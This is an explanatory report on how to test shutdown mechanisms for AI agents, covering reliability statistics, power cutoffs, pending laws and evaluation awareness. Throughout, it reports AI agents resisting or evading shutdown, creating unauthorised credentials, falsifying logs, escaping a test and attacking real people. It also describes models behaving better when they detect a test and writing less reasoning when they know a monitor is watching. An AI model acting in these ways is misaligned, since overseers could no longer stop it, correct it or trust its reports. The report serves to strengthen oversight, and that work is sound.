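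A halt is harder to test on copies that run on other people's hardware. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it and runs it as an agent in rented space at a data centre. The developer controls neither the adapted agent nor the machines. The agent creates unrecorded credentials and sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer could pass every test on its own servers without learning anything about this agent.

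A developer can rehearse reaching the people involved in a halt, much as European trading firms are required to check whether senior staff can contact each other out of hours. The developer could call each licensee on a random evening, ask who can stop the model there, and have that person stop one copy. This only works for copies the developer has licensed. Vermeer considers a local cutoff technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") and a global one almost impossible.

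Colgan and colleagues also argue that the failures on their ladder aren't independent. A capable system could deceive or persuade the people who would order a halt, falsify the monitoring, and compromise the computers that carry the order. That would be a common-cause failure, like that of the two trip breakers at Salem.

### Why cutting the power may not work

Colgan and colleagues call disconnecting a data centre from the grid "at best a weak backstop", even though it doesn't rely on any software inside the data centre. They describe five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including uncertainty about which building houses the agent. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible than training sites.

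Data centres also have backup power. The white paper cites two recent events in which on-site supplies kept data centres running after they lost their grid connections. Press and blog reports describe several similar cases. In Virginia in July 2024, about 70 data centres left the grid when a high-voltage line failed, according to an account republished by MishTalk. When another line malfunctioned in February 2025, about 40 data centres that had been using enough electricity for more than a million homes switched to backup power at the same moment.

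A data centre's backup batteries and generators respond to a deliberate cut by the utility just as they do to a failed power line, and operators test this response regularly. Every successful test is therefore evidence that cutting the grid supply won't stop the computers. If a site had fuel for a day, the agents in the example could take another 86 million actions before the generators ran out.

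The site's operator can switch off both the grid supply and the generators, so a willing operator doesn't need the utility's help. If the operator refuses, the utility can't cut all the power. A court could order the operator to act, but Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) notes that a rogue agent might copy itself elsewhere before the legal process finished. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than the authorities, but they think it could still be useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware whose location is known.

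A large live test would also endanger the grid, because electricity supply and demand have to stay in balance. The sudden drop in demand in February 2025 forced the grid operator to act quickly to prevent damage. In August 2026, data centres in the same part of the country dropped off the grid again. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reported flickering power in homes from Washington to Chicago. According to ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*, demand fell by 3.1 gigawatts in about 30 seconds and the grid took 11 minutes to settle.

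A test at one 100-megawatt site would be about a thirtieth of that size, and the operator could reduce the load gradually. During planned maintenance, it could move users' workloads out of one hall, cut the hall's grid and backup power, and check from outside that no machine there still responds. This would test the switches and the operator's knowledge of its wiring, but not whether a utility could stop the site without the operator's help.

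## What AI shutdown laws and proposals say about testing

A company that runs AI agents could start most of the live tests described so far without anyone's permission. A law could also require it to run them. Such a law can impose four separate duties: to have a halt mechanism, to test it, to report failed tests, and to let outsiders check. EU trading rules, for example, require firms to have a kill function and to test it every year. AI laws and proposals mostly focus on the first duty.

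### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, so the introduced text is still the current version. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress convenes on 3 January.

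The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue a rule requiring these companies to maintain "a technical capability" to:

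- stop inference, which means running a trained model to produce output
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The Secretary must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the operations that depend on it to an earlier version. The sponsors' press release, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents slowing the system as a requirement, but the bill only requires the Secretary to consider it.

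The bill doesn't explicitly require companies to test any of this. The department might argue that "maintain" includes testing, because a mechanism that has silently failed is no longer a capability, and it might then write a test schedule into its rule. A company could challenge that reading, and US courts stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes in 2024. The department would also have to publish standards for shutting a system down, but these would be voluntary and due three months after the rule. The bill also doesn't define "shut down", so a company that tested its own mechanism would have to decide whether stopping all but three of 10,000 agents counted as a pass.

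The Secretary couldn't use the emergency power to order a drill, because the power applies only after the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.

Companies have 15 days to report any event that the same term covers. It covers loss of control, interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. It also covers a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. These events count only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". A scheduled drill is structured testing, so a company whose agents ignored a stop order during one wouldn't have to tell the government.

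The exclusion makes sense because red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and companies might look for fewer weaknesses if they had to report every bad result. But Congress could keep the exclusion for tests of a model's behaviour and still require reports when a halt mechanism fails. It would probably have to add such failures to the definition of an incident. If a stop order fails because somebody let a credential expire, the failure involves neither interference nor misbehaviour by the AI, so it may not count as an incident even outside a test. Any nonpublic information that companies submitted would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws, which should make them less reluctant to report but would also keep failures from the public.

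Broadband Breakfast points out that the July break-in began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill might not have applied to it. The red-teaming exclusion arguably ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. It is harder to argue that the model met the revenue threshold, since an unreleased model has no customers. Read strictly, the threshold could also exempt a new model until the calendar year after its release. The Secretary must update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems every year and could close these gaps, but the bill gives the Secretary no such power over the definition of an incident.

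The bill requires outside verification only after an ordered shutdown. The company confirms that it has carried out the order, and the Secretary must then check by audit, inspection or other forensic review. The company must also preserve the model's weights, so a thorough audit would need to check that nobody had used them to restart the system. Before an emergency, the Secretary could investigate and subpoena test records, but the bill doesn't require the company to have any.

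Another clause excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company that tests can therefore find and repair a defect without being fined. A company that never tests may never discover the defect, so the 30 days never begin. Read literally, the clause also covers a defect that first appears when the Secretary orders a shutdown. The company could take 30 days to repair it and avoid fines of up to $20 million a day, or $600 million in all. Limiting the protection to defects that a company finds in its own tests would give companies a reason to test.

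Lieu is drafting a second bill. *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it will cover AI safety, testing and disclosure, and that he plans to release it before the end of the year. Lieu thinks Congress should set broad standards and let agencies work out the details, because specific requirements might need to change as the technology does. That is a fair reason to keep a fixed test interval out of a statute, but a weaker reason to leave out the duty to test, since IEC 61511 requires proof tests and lets each plant calculate how often to run them.

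As introduced, another pending House bill, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would stop states from adding their own rules on how AI developers disclose risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast. Audits and reports are the obvious ways for a state to learn that a halt mechanism has failed. In November one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would keep more protective state laws, but no bill text had followed by the end of the month.

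### California's veto and its new recommendations

In 2024, the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully before they began training it. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, also lists annual audits and a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The bill didn't explicitly require developers to rehearse a shutdown, but auditors could have asked each year for evidence that one would work.

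After the veto, California convened experts to propose other rules. Their 2025 report didn't mention a kill switch, according to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*. SB 53, the state's current law on the most capable models, has no shutdown requirement. The text that Counsel Stack reproduces requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

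Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September 2026. It directs state agencies and places no shutdown duty on AI companies. It sped up two new laws, one on independent organisations that assess AI systems and one creating a state registry of AI auditors. The order also led to an advisory group of four experts. They were to consider proposals including a compulsory emergency shutoff and independent verifiers working inside AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). One of the experts, Jason Goldman, said the order dealt with "whether a model can be reliably shut down", which is a question about testing.

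The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), it calls for "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting models down, and for state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost (2026), in *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, reports that the state would use this power when a company refused to contain a dangerous system, and that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they could shut their models down.

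Because a demonstration is a test, the report goes further than the federal bill. How much a demonstration proves depends on how often the developer repeats it. If one software update in 50 breaks the halt mechanism without anyone noticing, there is a 65% chance that the mechanism is broken after a year of weekly updates, even if the first demonstration succeeded. Legislators would also need to specify how much the company has to stop, since stopping a single agent proves much less than stopping everything running in a region.

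The panel paid more attention to who does the checking. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies keep working with them. The report recommends that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lack independence or expertise. It also suggests that officials might assign auditors rather than let the companies choose them. An auditor who doesn't depend on the developer for work could make a shutdown test harder to prepare for by choosing the day and the agents to stop.

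The report would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. If OpenAI had treated its first alert, on 27 June, as a reportable incident, a 48-hour deadline would have fallen on 29 June and a 15-day deadline on 12 July, after the break-in at Hugging Face had begun. The governor's summary does not cover reporting a failed drill that does no harm.

These recommendations bind nobody until the legislature acts. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

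### The European stop button and the British refusal

The EU's AI Act has been law since August 2024. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that employers use to screen job applicants, be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". Engineers at chemical plants use similar wording. Meeting this requirement takes more than cutting off the model's output, because a system that stops halfway through a task can leave a hazard behind.

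The Act comes closer than the American bill to requiring a test of the stop function. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must test it against measures chosen in advance, and the tests must show that it meets the Act's requirements, including the one on human oversight. But the Act sets no interval for repeating a stop test, and a provider doesn't have to report a failed test as a serious incident if it harms nobody. For most kinds of high-risk system, the provider also assesses its own compliance.

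Whether the stop rule applies depends on how people use a system. A powerful general-purpose model isn't high-risk merely because it is powerful, so the rule may not cover a coding agent that could do great damage if it escaped. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

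Britain's government has refused to create a shutdown power. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, reported in early September that members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. Days later the Cabinet Office replied that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*). It reasoned that blocking a model inside Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which cites the BBC.

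Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, found the British parliament's rejection of an AI off switch understandable. He thinks one country can't operate such a switch without the cooperation of AI providers and the wider infrastructure, according to Monitor's Slovenian report *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026). *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models.

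### Microsoft's "tested backstop"

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) is more explicit about testing than most of the official texts. It recommends that high-consequence AI systems have a safety brake controlled from outside the system, as a "tested backstop" that can pause, isolate or terminate unauthorised activity. Every agent would have its own identity and an accountable owner, which would help to avoid shared credentials like those at OpenAI. Controls outside the model would keep records that others could verify independently.

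Microsoft proposes mandatory reporting of critical incidents and, separately, protected sharing of vulnerabilities, near misses and warning signals. A failed shutdown drill fits well in the second category, where a company could disclose it without inviting a penalty and other companies could check for the same fault. Microsoft also wants governments to run exercises for severe incidents, some across borders, and learn from them. The paper's executive summary doesn't give a test interval or define a pass. Microsoft sells AI and cloud services, so it has an interest in how lawmakers write these rules.

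Microsoft is also asking Congress to let officials halt the release of the most capable models by mid-2027, according to *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026). Officials can block a release by refusing permission, but stopping a system that is already running requires a working shutdown mechanism.

The table compares the duties in the main texts, with their status in early December 2026:

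| Text | Legal status | Have a halt capability | Test it | Report failed tests | Outside verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in a House committee | Yes | No explicit duty | No | Only after an ordered shutdown |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes | No explicit duty | Safety incidents only | Annual audit |
| California SB 53 | In force | No | No | Critical incidents only | No audit duty |
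| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Recommendations | Yes | Demonstration | Incidents, within 48 hours | Licensed auditors |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Enacted, with a delay proposed | Yes | Before sale | Serious incidents only | Mostly self-assessment |
| *AI Safety Can't Wait* | Company proposal | For high-consequence systems | Yes, no interval given | Protected sharing of near misses | Verifiable records |

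### Objections to a mandate

A forced shutdown could do more harm than the incident that prompted it. Stopping a model everywhere is dangerous if hospitals or power companies depend on it. H.R. 9917 partly addresses this risk by including milder measures and requiring that an order be proportionate. But a proportionate response is possible only if the milder measures work. A company that has never practised moving users to an earlier model may find in an emergency that it has to close the service to everyone. The risk of disruption is therefore a reason to test the milder measures in advance.

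Compulsory tests would also cause some disruption, though a well-designed rule could keep it small. If each monthly test interrupted service for ten minutes for a random 1% of users, the average user would lose 1.2 minutes a year, compared with 60 minutes from a single hour-long halt for everyone.

The British objection about reach is strong against a switch that only blocks access from one country. It is weaker in the United States, where several leading developers are based and the government can give them orders directly. Even there, an order to a developer wouldn't stop copies of a model that others had already downloaded. Reynolds's worry about losing access to new models seems to apply more to a broad power over AI companies than to a duty to test a mechanism they already have.

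A government could also misuse the power. H.R. 9917 would require companies to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identified as posing a risk of a covered incident, or merely of breaking the law or the terms of service. An official could use this capability against a political opponent. The main safeguard is that an emergency order requires a covered incident, but the Secretary decides whether one has occurred. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling.

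Supporters can reply that the government already acts without such a law. It cut off access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 and gave the company no details of its security concern. A statute with a defined trigger, a report to Congress and a right of appeal would at least give a court a standard for judging an order. This reply is weaker because the bill leaves the government's other powers in place, so the government could still act outside the bill's procedure.

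It is hard to define when an emergency response should begin. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger one. H.R. 9917 offers a threshold, but its definition of a loss of control includes any case in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. A strict official could apply that to a trivial error, while one reluctant to act might wait for deaths. Officials and companies could practise this decision on invented cases to find out how far they disagree, without stopping any system.

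Most of these objections are to the power to order a shutdown, and they are much weaker against the duties to test, report and verify. A legislature could impose those duties without letting any official switch a system off.

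## What a passed test proves when the system is an AI model

A company that stops ten of its agents every day will soon have hundreds of passed tests. How much they prove depends partly on their number, which simple statistics can account for. It also depends on whether a real emergency would resemble the tests, which is harder to judge for an AI model than for a valve.

### Counting passes

If a halt fails with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with n passes and no failures:

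p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound, and the approximation is known as the rule of three. After 300 passes the bound is about 1 in 100. The true figure may be much lower, but 300 passes can't show that. Exact numbers for each grade are:

| Failure probability below | Grade reached | Passes needed, 95% confidence | Passes needed, 99% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
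| 1 in 10 | SIL 1 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | SIL 2 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | SIL 3 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | SIL 4 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Testing a single valve 299 times would take three centuries at one test a year, but repeated testing is more practical for software. At the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, engineers ran the final version of the computerised protection system through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence. A company that stops ten agents a day could collect 299 passes in a month and 2,995 in ten months.

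If one test fails, the company needs 473 tests instead of 299 to support a claim that the mechanism fails less than 1 time in 100. It can't dismiss the failure as a fluke and start counting again, because a mechanism that fails 1 time in 100 will eventually pass 299 tests in a row, after about 1,900 tests on average, even if nobody repairs anything.

The bound holds only if the tests are independent, the system stays the same from the first test until the demand, and the tests resemble the demand. All three assumptions can fail for an AI halt mechanism.

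### Faults that arrive with changes

The formula λT/2 suits a valve because dirt and corrosion take time to jam it, but software doesn't corrode. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains that PFDavg is mainly a measure for hardware, with its proof tests and repair times. For software, the paper uses a constant probability of failure on each demand, regardless of how many came before.

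A stop command that worked on Monday will very probably work on Friday unless an engineer has changed the code, the permissions or the model in between. So the company should run most of its tests after such changes.

Take again a company that updates its software every week, where one update in 50 breaks the halt mechanism. If every test finds the fault and engineers repair it at once, three schedules compare as follows:

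| When the company tests | Tests a year | Share of time with a broken halt mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediately after every fourth update | 13 | 3.0% |
| Every day | 365 | 0.14% |
| One hour after every update | 52 | 0.01% |

Testing after each update works better than testing daily and takes a seventh as many tests. Testing the update in one region before releasing it to the others would be better still.

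The difficulty is knowing which changes matter. In November 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, had a serious network failure. The trigger was a change to the permissions of a database system, as Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains. An engineer who edits database permissions may not think of testing a stop command afterwards. Other changes happen outside the company, for instance when a cloud provider alters its login service. Slower tests by the clock are still useful for catching changes that nobody noticed. (A credential with a known expiry date needs only a calendar reminder.)

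Strictly, each update also resets the count of passes to zero. At ten tests a day and one update a week, no version gets more than 70 tests, and 70 passes give a bound of about 4%. The company would need 43 tests a day to reach a bound of 1 in 100 before the next update. Resetting the count is probably too strict, because most updates don't affect the halt mechanism and earlier passes are still some evidence. How much weight to give them is a judgement, like the number of imaginary hours that engineers assign to a handbook failure rate.

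The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* similarly argues that testing the models themselves before release is still necessary but shouldn't be the main means of control. It would put more weight on gradual release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. A halt test after each significant change could be a condition of that authorisation.

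### A thousand passes that count as one

Suppose the company orders 1,000 of its 10,000 agents to stop on Tuesday, and they all do. The rule of three would put the failure probability below 0.3% if the tests were independent, but all 1,000 orders came from the same controller and relied on the same permission. If somebody removes that permission by mistake on Wednesday, none of the 10,000 agents will stop.

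Tuesday's 1,000 runs repeated the same test of the permission, so they count as only one test. After a single pass, the 95% upper confidence bound on how often the permission is wrong is 95%, so the pass proves almost nothing about that rate.

Suppose the permission is wrong on 2% of days, and an agent otherwise fails to stop one time in 100,000. There is a 97% chance that all 1,000 tests on a random day will pass. The company would then report a failure probability below 0.3% when the real one is 2%. To show that the permission is wrong less than 2% of the time, it would need passes on 149 separate occasions, however many agents it stopped on each.

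Two tests of the permission count separately only if it could have changed between them. If a wrong permission stays wrong until the next weekly update, seven days of tests count as one test of it. A month of tests at ten a day then tests the permission about four times, and four passes give a bound of 53%. The same 300 tests can show that faults arising separately in each agent are rare, but they provide very little evidence about a fault that all the agents share.

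The company can reduce this problem by changing permissions in one region at a time and testing a stop there before moving on, for the same reason that plants stagger tests of redundant valves. A mistake would then disable the halt in one region instead of five, although all five would still share the same controller.

### A halt of a new kind

On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the database failure, Cloudflare had another outage when its engineers used a kill switch that disables individual rules, the instructions that decide what to do with each web request. The engineers followed the written procedure and had used the switch several times in earlier incidents, but this was the first time they had applied it to a rule that runs another set of rules.

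According to Cloudflare (2025), the switch skipped the rule as intended, but a later piece of code needed the rule's result and produced an error without it. The fault had been in the code for many years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handled.

Here the old passes were genuine and the faulty code hadn't changed, but those passes didn't cover this kind of halt. Cloudflare was also running a newer version of the software without the fault, so a trial on a server with that version would have passed too.

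A small gap in what the tests cover can dominate the result. If a company has 299 passes but one real demand in ten is of a kind it has never tested, the bound for all demands is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.11

That isn't even good enough for SIL 1. The company could list the kinds of halt it might need, by type of agent, software version and cause, and pick its tests at random from the list, but this helps only with kinds that somebody has thought of.

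Cloudflare's order also reached every server within seconds, with no gradual rollout. An emergency halt has to be that fast, but the speed leaves no time to notice that the halt itself is doing damage. In this case the engineers were only turning off an internal test tool they didn't need, so there was no hurry, and they could have tried the switch on a few servers first.

### When the model recognises the test

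A valve closes the same way whether or not a technician is testing it, but a model's behaviour can depend on anything in its input, including signs of a test. In some experiments, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. A model that did this only when it detected no signs of a test could pass every drill.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from its pre-release tests of models. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, adds that a Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading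 it.

The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 would resist a halt. The model can consider the possibility that it is under test without believing it, and it can believe it and still behave as it would otherwise. Interpreting the figure also requires knowing how often the model raises this possibility in real tasks. If it did so in 96% of those too, the thought wouldn't distinguish tests from real use, and the model's behaviour in tests could still be a good guide to its behaviour in real use.

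cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates awareness from evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is under test. For halts, invariance is what matters. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring it. Investigators examined the model's internal activity, and in 43% of transcripts they judged that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the choices changed, or by how much.

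(An earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it was under test in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The 29%, 43% and 96% come from different measures, so they don't form a trend.)

A small experiment did measure a change in behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour:

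| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Testing Fable 5.2 only with the line would have underestimated its cheating by a factor of nearly five. The work took only a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. It also concerns cheating rather than shutdown, and a model that cheats less when it recognises a test might still stop on command every time. But it shows that a single sentence can greatly change the result for one version of a model and not for the version before it.

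Even experts with good access to the models disagree about why models do well in tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

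Suppose, as a worst case, that a model always stops when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 96% of drills but never in a real emergency. Only about 12 of 299 passed drills would then be evidence of how it behaves in a real emergency. Twelve passes give a bound of 22% instead of 1%, and the company would need about 7,500 drills to get back to 1%. There is no evidence that any model behaves like this, but the example shows why the number of passes alone can't establish how reliably a model will stop in a real emergency.

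Models also make the opposite mistake and treat real targets as simulated. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people uninvolved in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that repeated the situation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

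A model might therefore mistake a real emergency for a drill, and models don't always behave well when they think they are in a drill. Mythos 5 did harm partly while reasoning that nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The same rule makes sense for halts, so a company shouldn't excuse a model that resists a stop order in a drill just because the model knew it was a drill.

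### Stopping the model from outside

The best way to address these problems is to use a halt that doesn't require the model to do anything. If the operating system ends the agent's process, or the network drops its traffic, it makes no difference whether the model detects a test. The mechanism is then ordinary equipment, so the company can apply the rule of three to it, subject to the problems with changes, shared causes and new kinds of halt.

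The company still has to show that the mechanism is outside the model's reach. An engineer can log in with an agent's own credentials, try to use the halt controller and confirm that access is denied. This tests only the permissions the agent is supposed to have, so it doesn't cover an agent that has gained others, like the agents at OpenAI that created administrator accounts in July 2026.

An outside halt also leaves detection untested, and no halt can be more reliable than the detection that triggers it. Companies often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and its written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected, as they report in the technical report behind it,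 *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

One of those properties is that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem. AISI asked models to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best model solved problems that would take about six. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

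### Making emergency stops look routine

A company could also use the same command and the same path for emergency stops as for ordinary ones, which happen all the time, such as when agents finish their work or engineers install an update. The command itself would then give the model no sign of an emergency. If the company stops and restarts each of its 10,000 agents once a day at a random moment, it gets 10,000 tests a day under real working conditions. Unlike the trip breakers at Salem, software doesn't wear out from frequent use.

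Random timing is important because if routine stops came only between tasks, a stop in the middle of a task would be a sign that something was wrong, and the company would have no record of how its agents respond to one.

An agent that is doing something forbidden has a record of its actions in its input, so it could respond to a stop differently from an agent doing permitted work, even if the command looks the same. Routine stops rarely catch an agent in this state. If one stop in 100,000 does, the company will get one such test every ten days and take about eight years to get 299.

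Getting more evidence than routine stops provide would require staging the misbehaviour, and the model might recognise the staging. Routine stops also never happen to all the agents at once, so they don't test the load of a full halt.

### Testing the mechanism and the model separately

Many shutdowns have two steps. The controller signals the agent to finish safely, and if the agent is still running after, say, 30 seconds, the operating system ends its process. A drill that records only whether the agent stopped within a minute will pass if either step works. The NRC found the same weakness in tests that operated both trip devices at once, and the remedy here is also to test each part alone.

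Engineers can test the outside mechanism with a simple dummy program that ignores the shutdown request, so that only the mechanism can stop it. If the program stops, the mechanism worked. But a dummy has no tools or permissions, so the test doesn't show what would happen with an agent that has programs running on other machines.

To test the model's response, engineers can send the request in an isolated environment, with the second step held in reserve. They check whether the agent stops, how long it takes and whether it leaves its work in a safe state. They can also compare runs that mention a test with runs that don't, as peralice did. This takes many runs if failures are rare. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 1% and a 3% failure rate, they would need about 770 runs of each kind.

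A difference between the two groups would show that the model's response depends on recognising a test. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because the model may behave consistently or may have suspected a test in both groups, since removing the line that mentions a test doesn't remove the suspicion. The second explanation is quite possible for a model that considers the idea of a test 96% of the time.

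For now, a company has good reason to calculate the reliability of its shutdown system from the outside mechanism alone, without assuming the model will cooperate. Tests of the model's response are still worth running because they can reveal that it fails to stop or leaves its work in a dangerous state.
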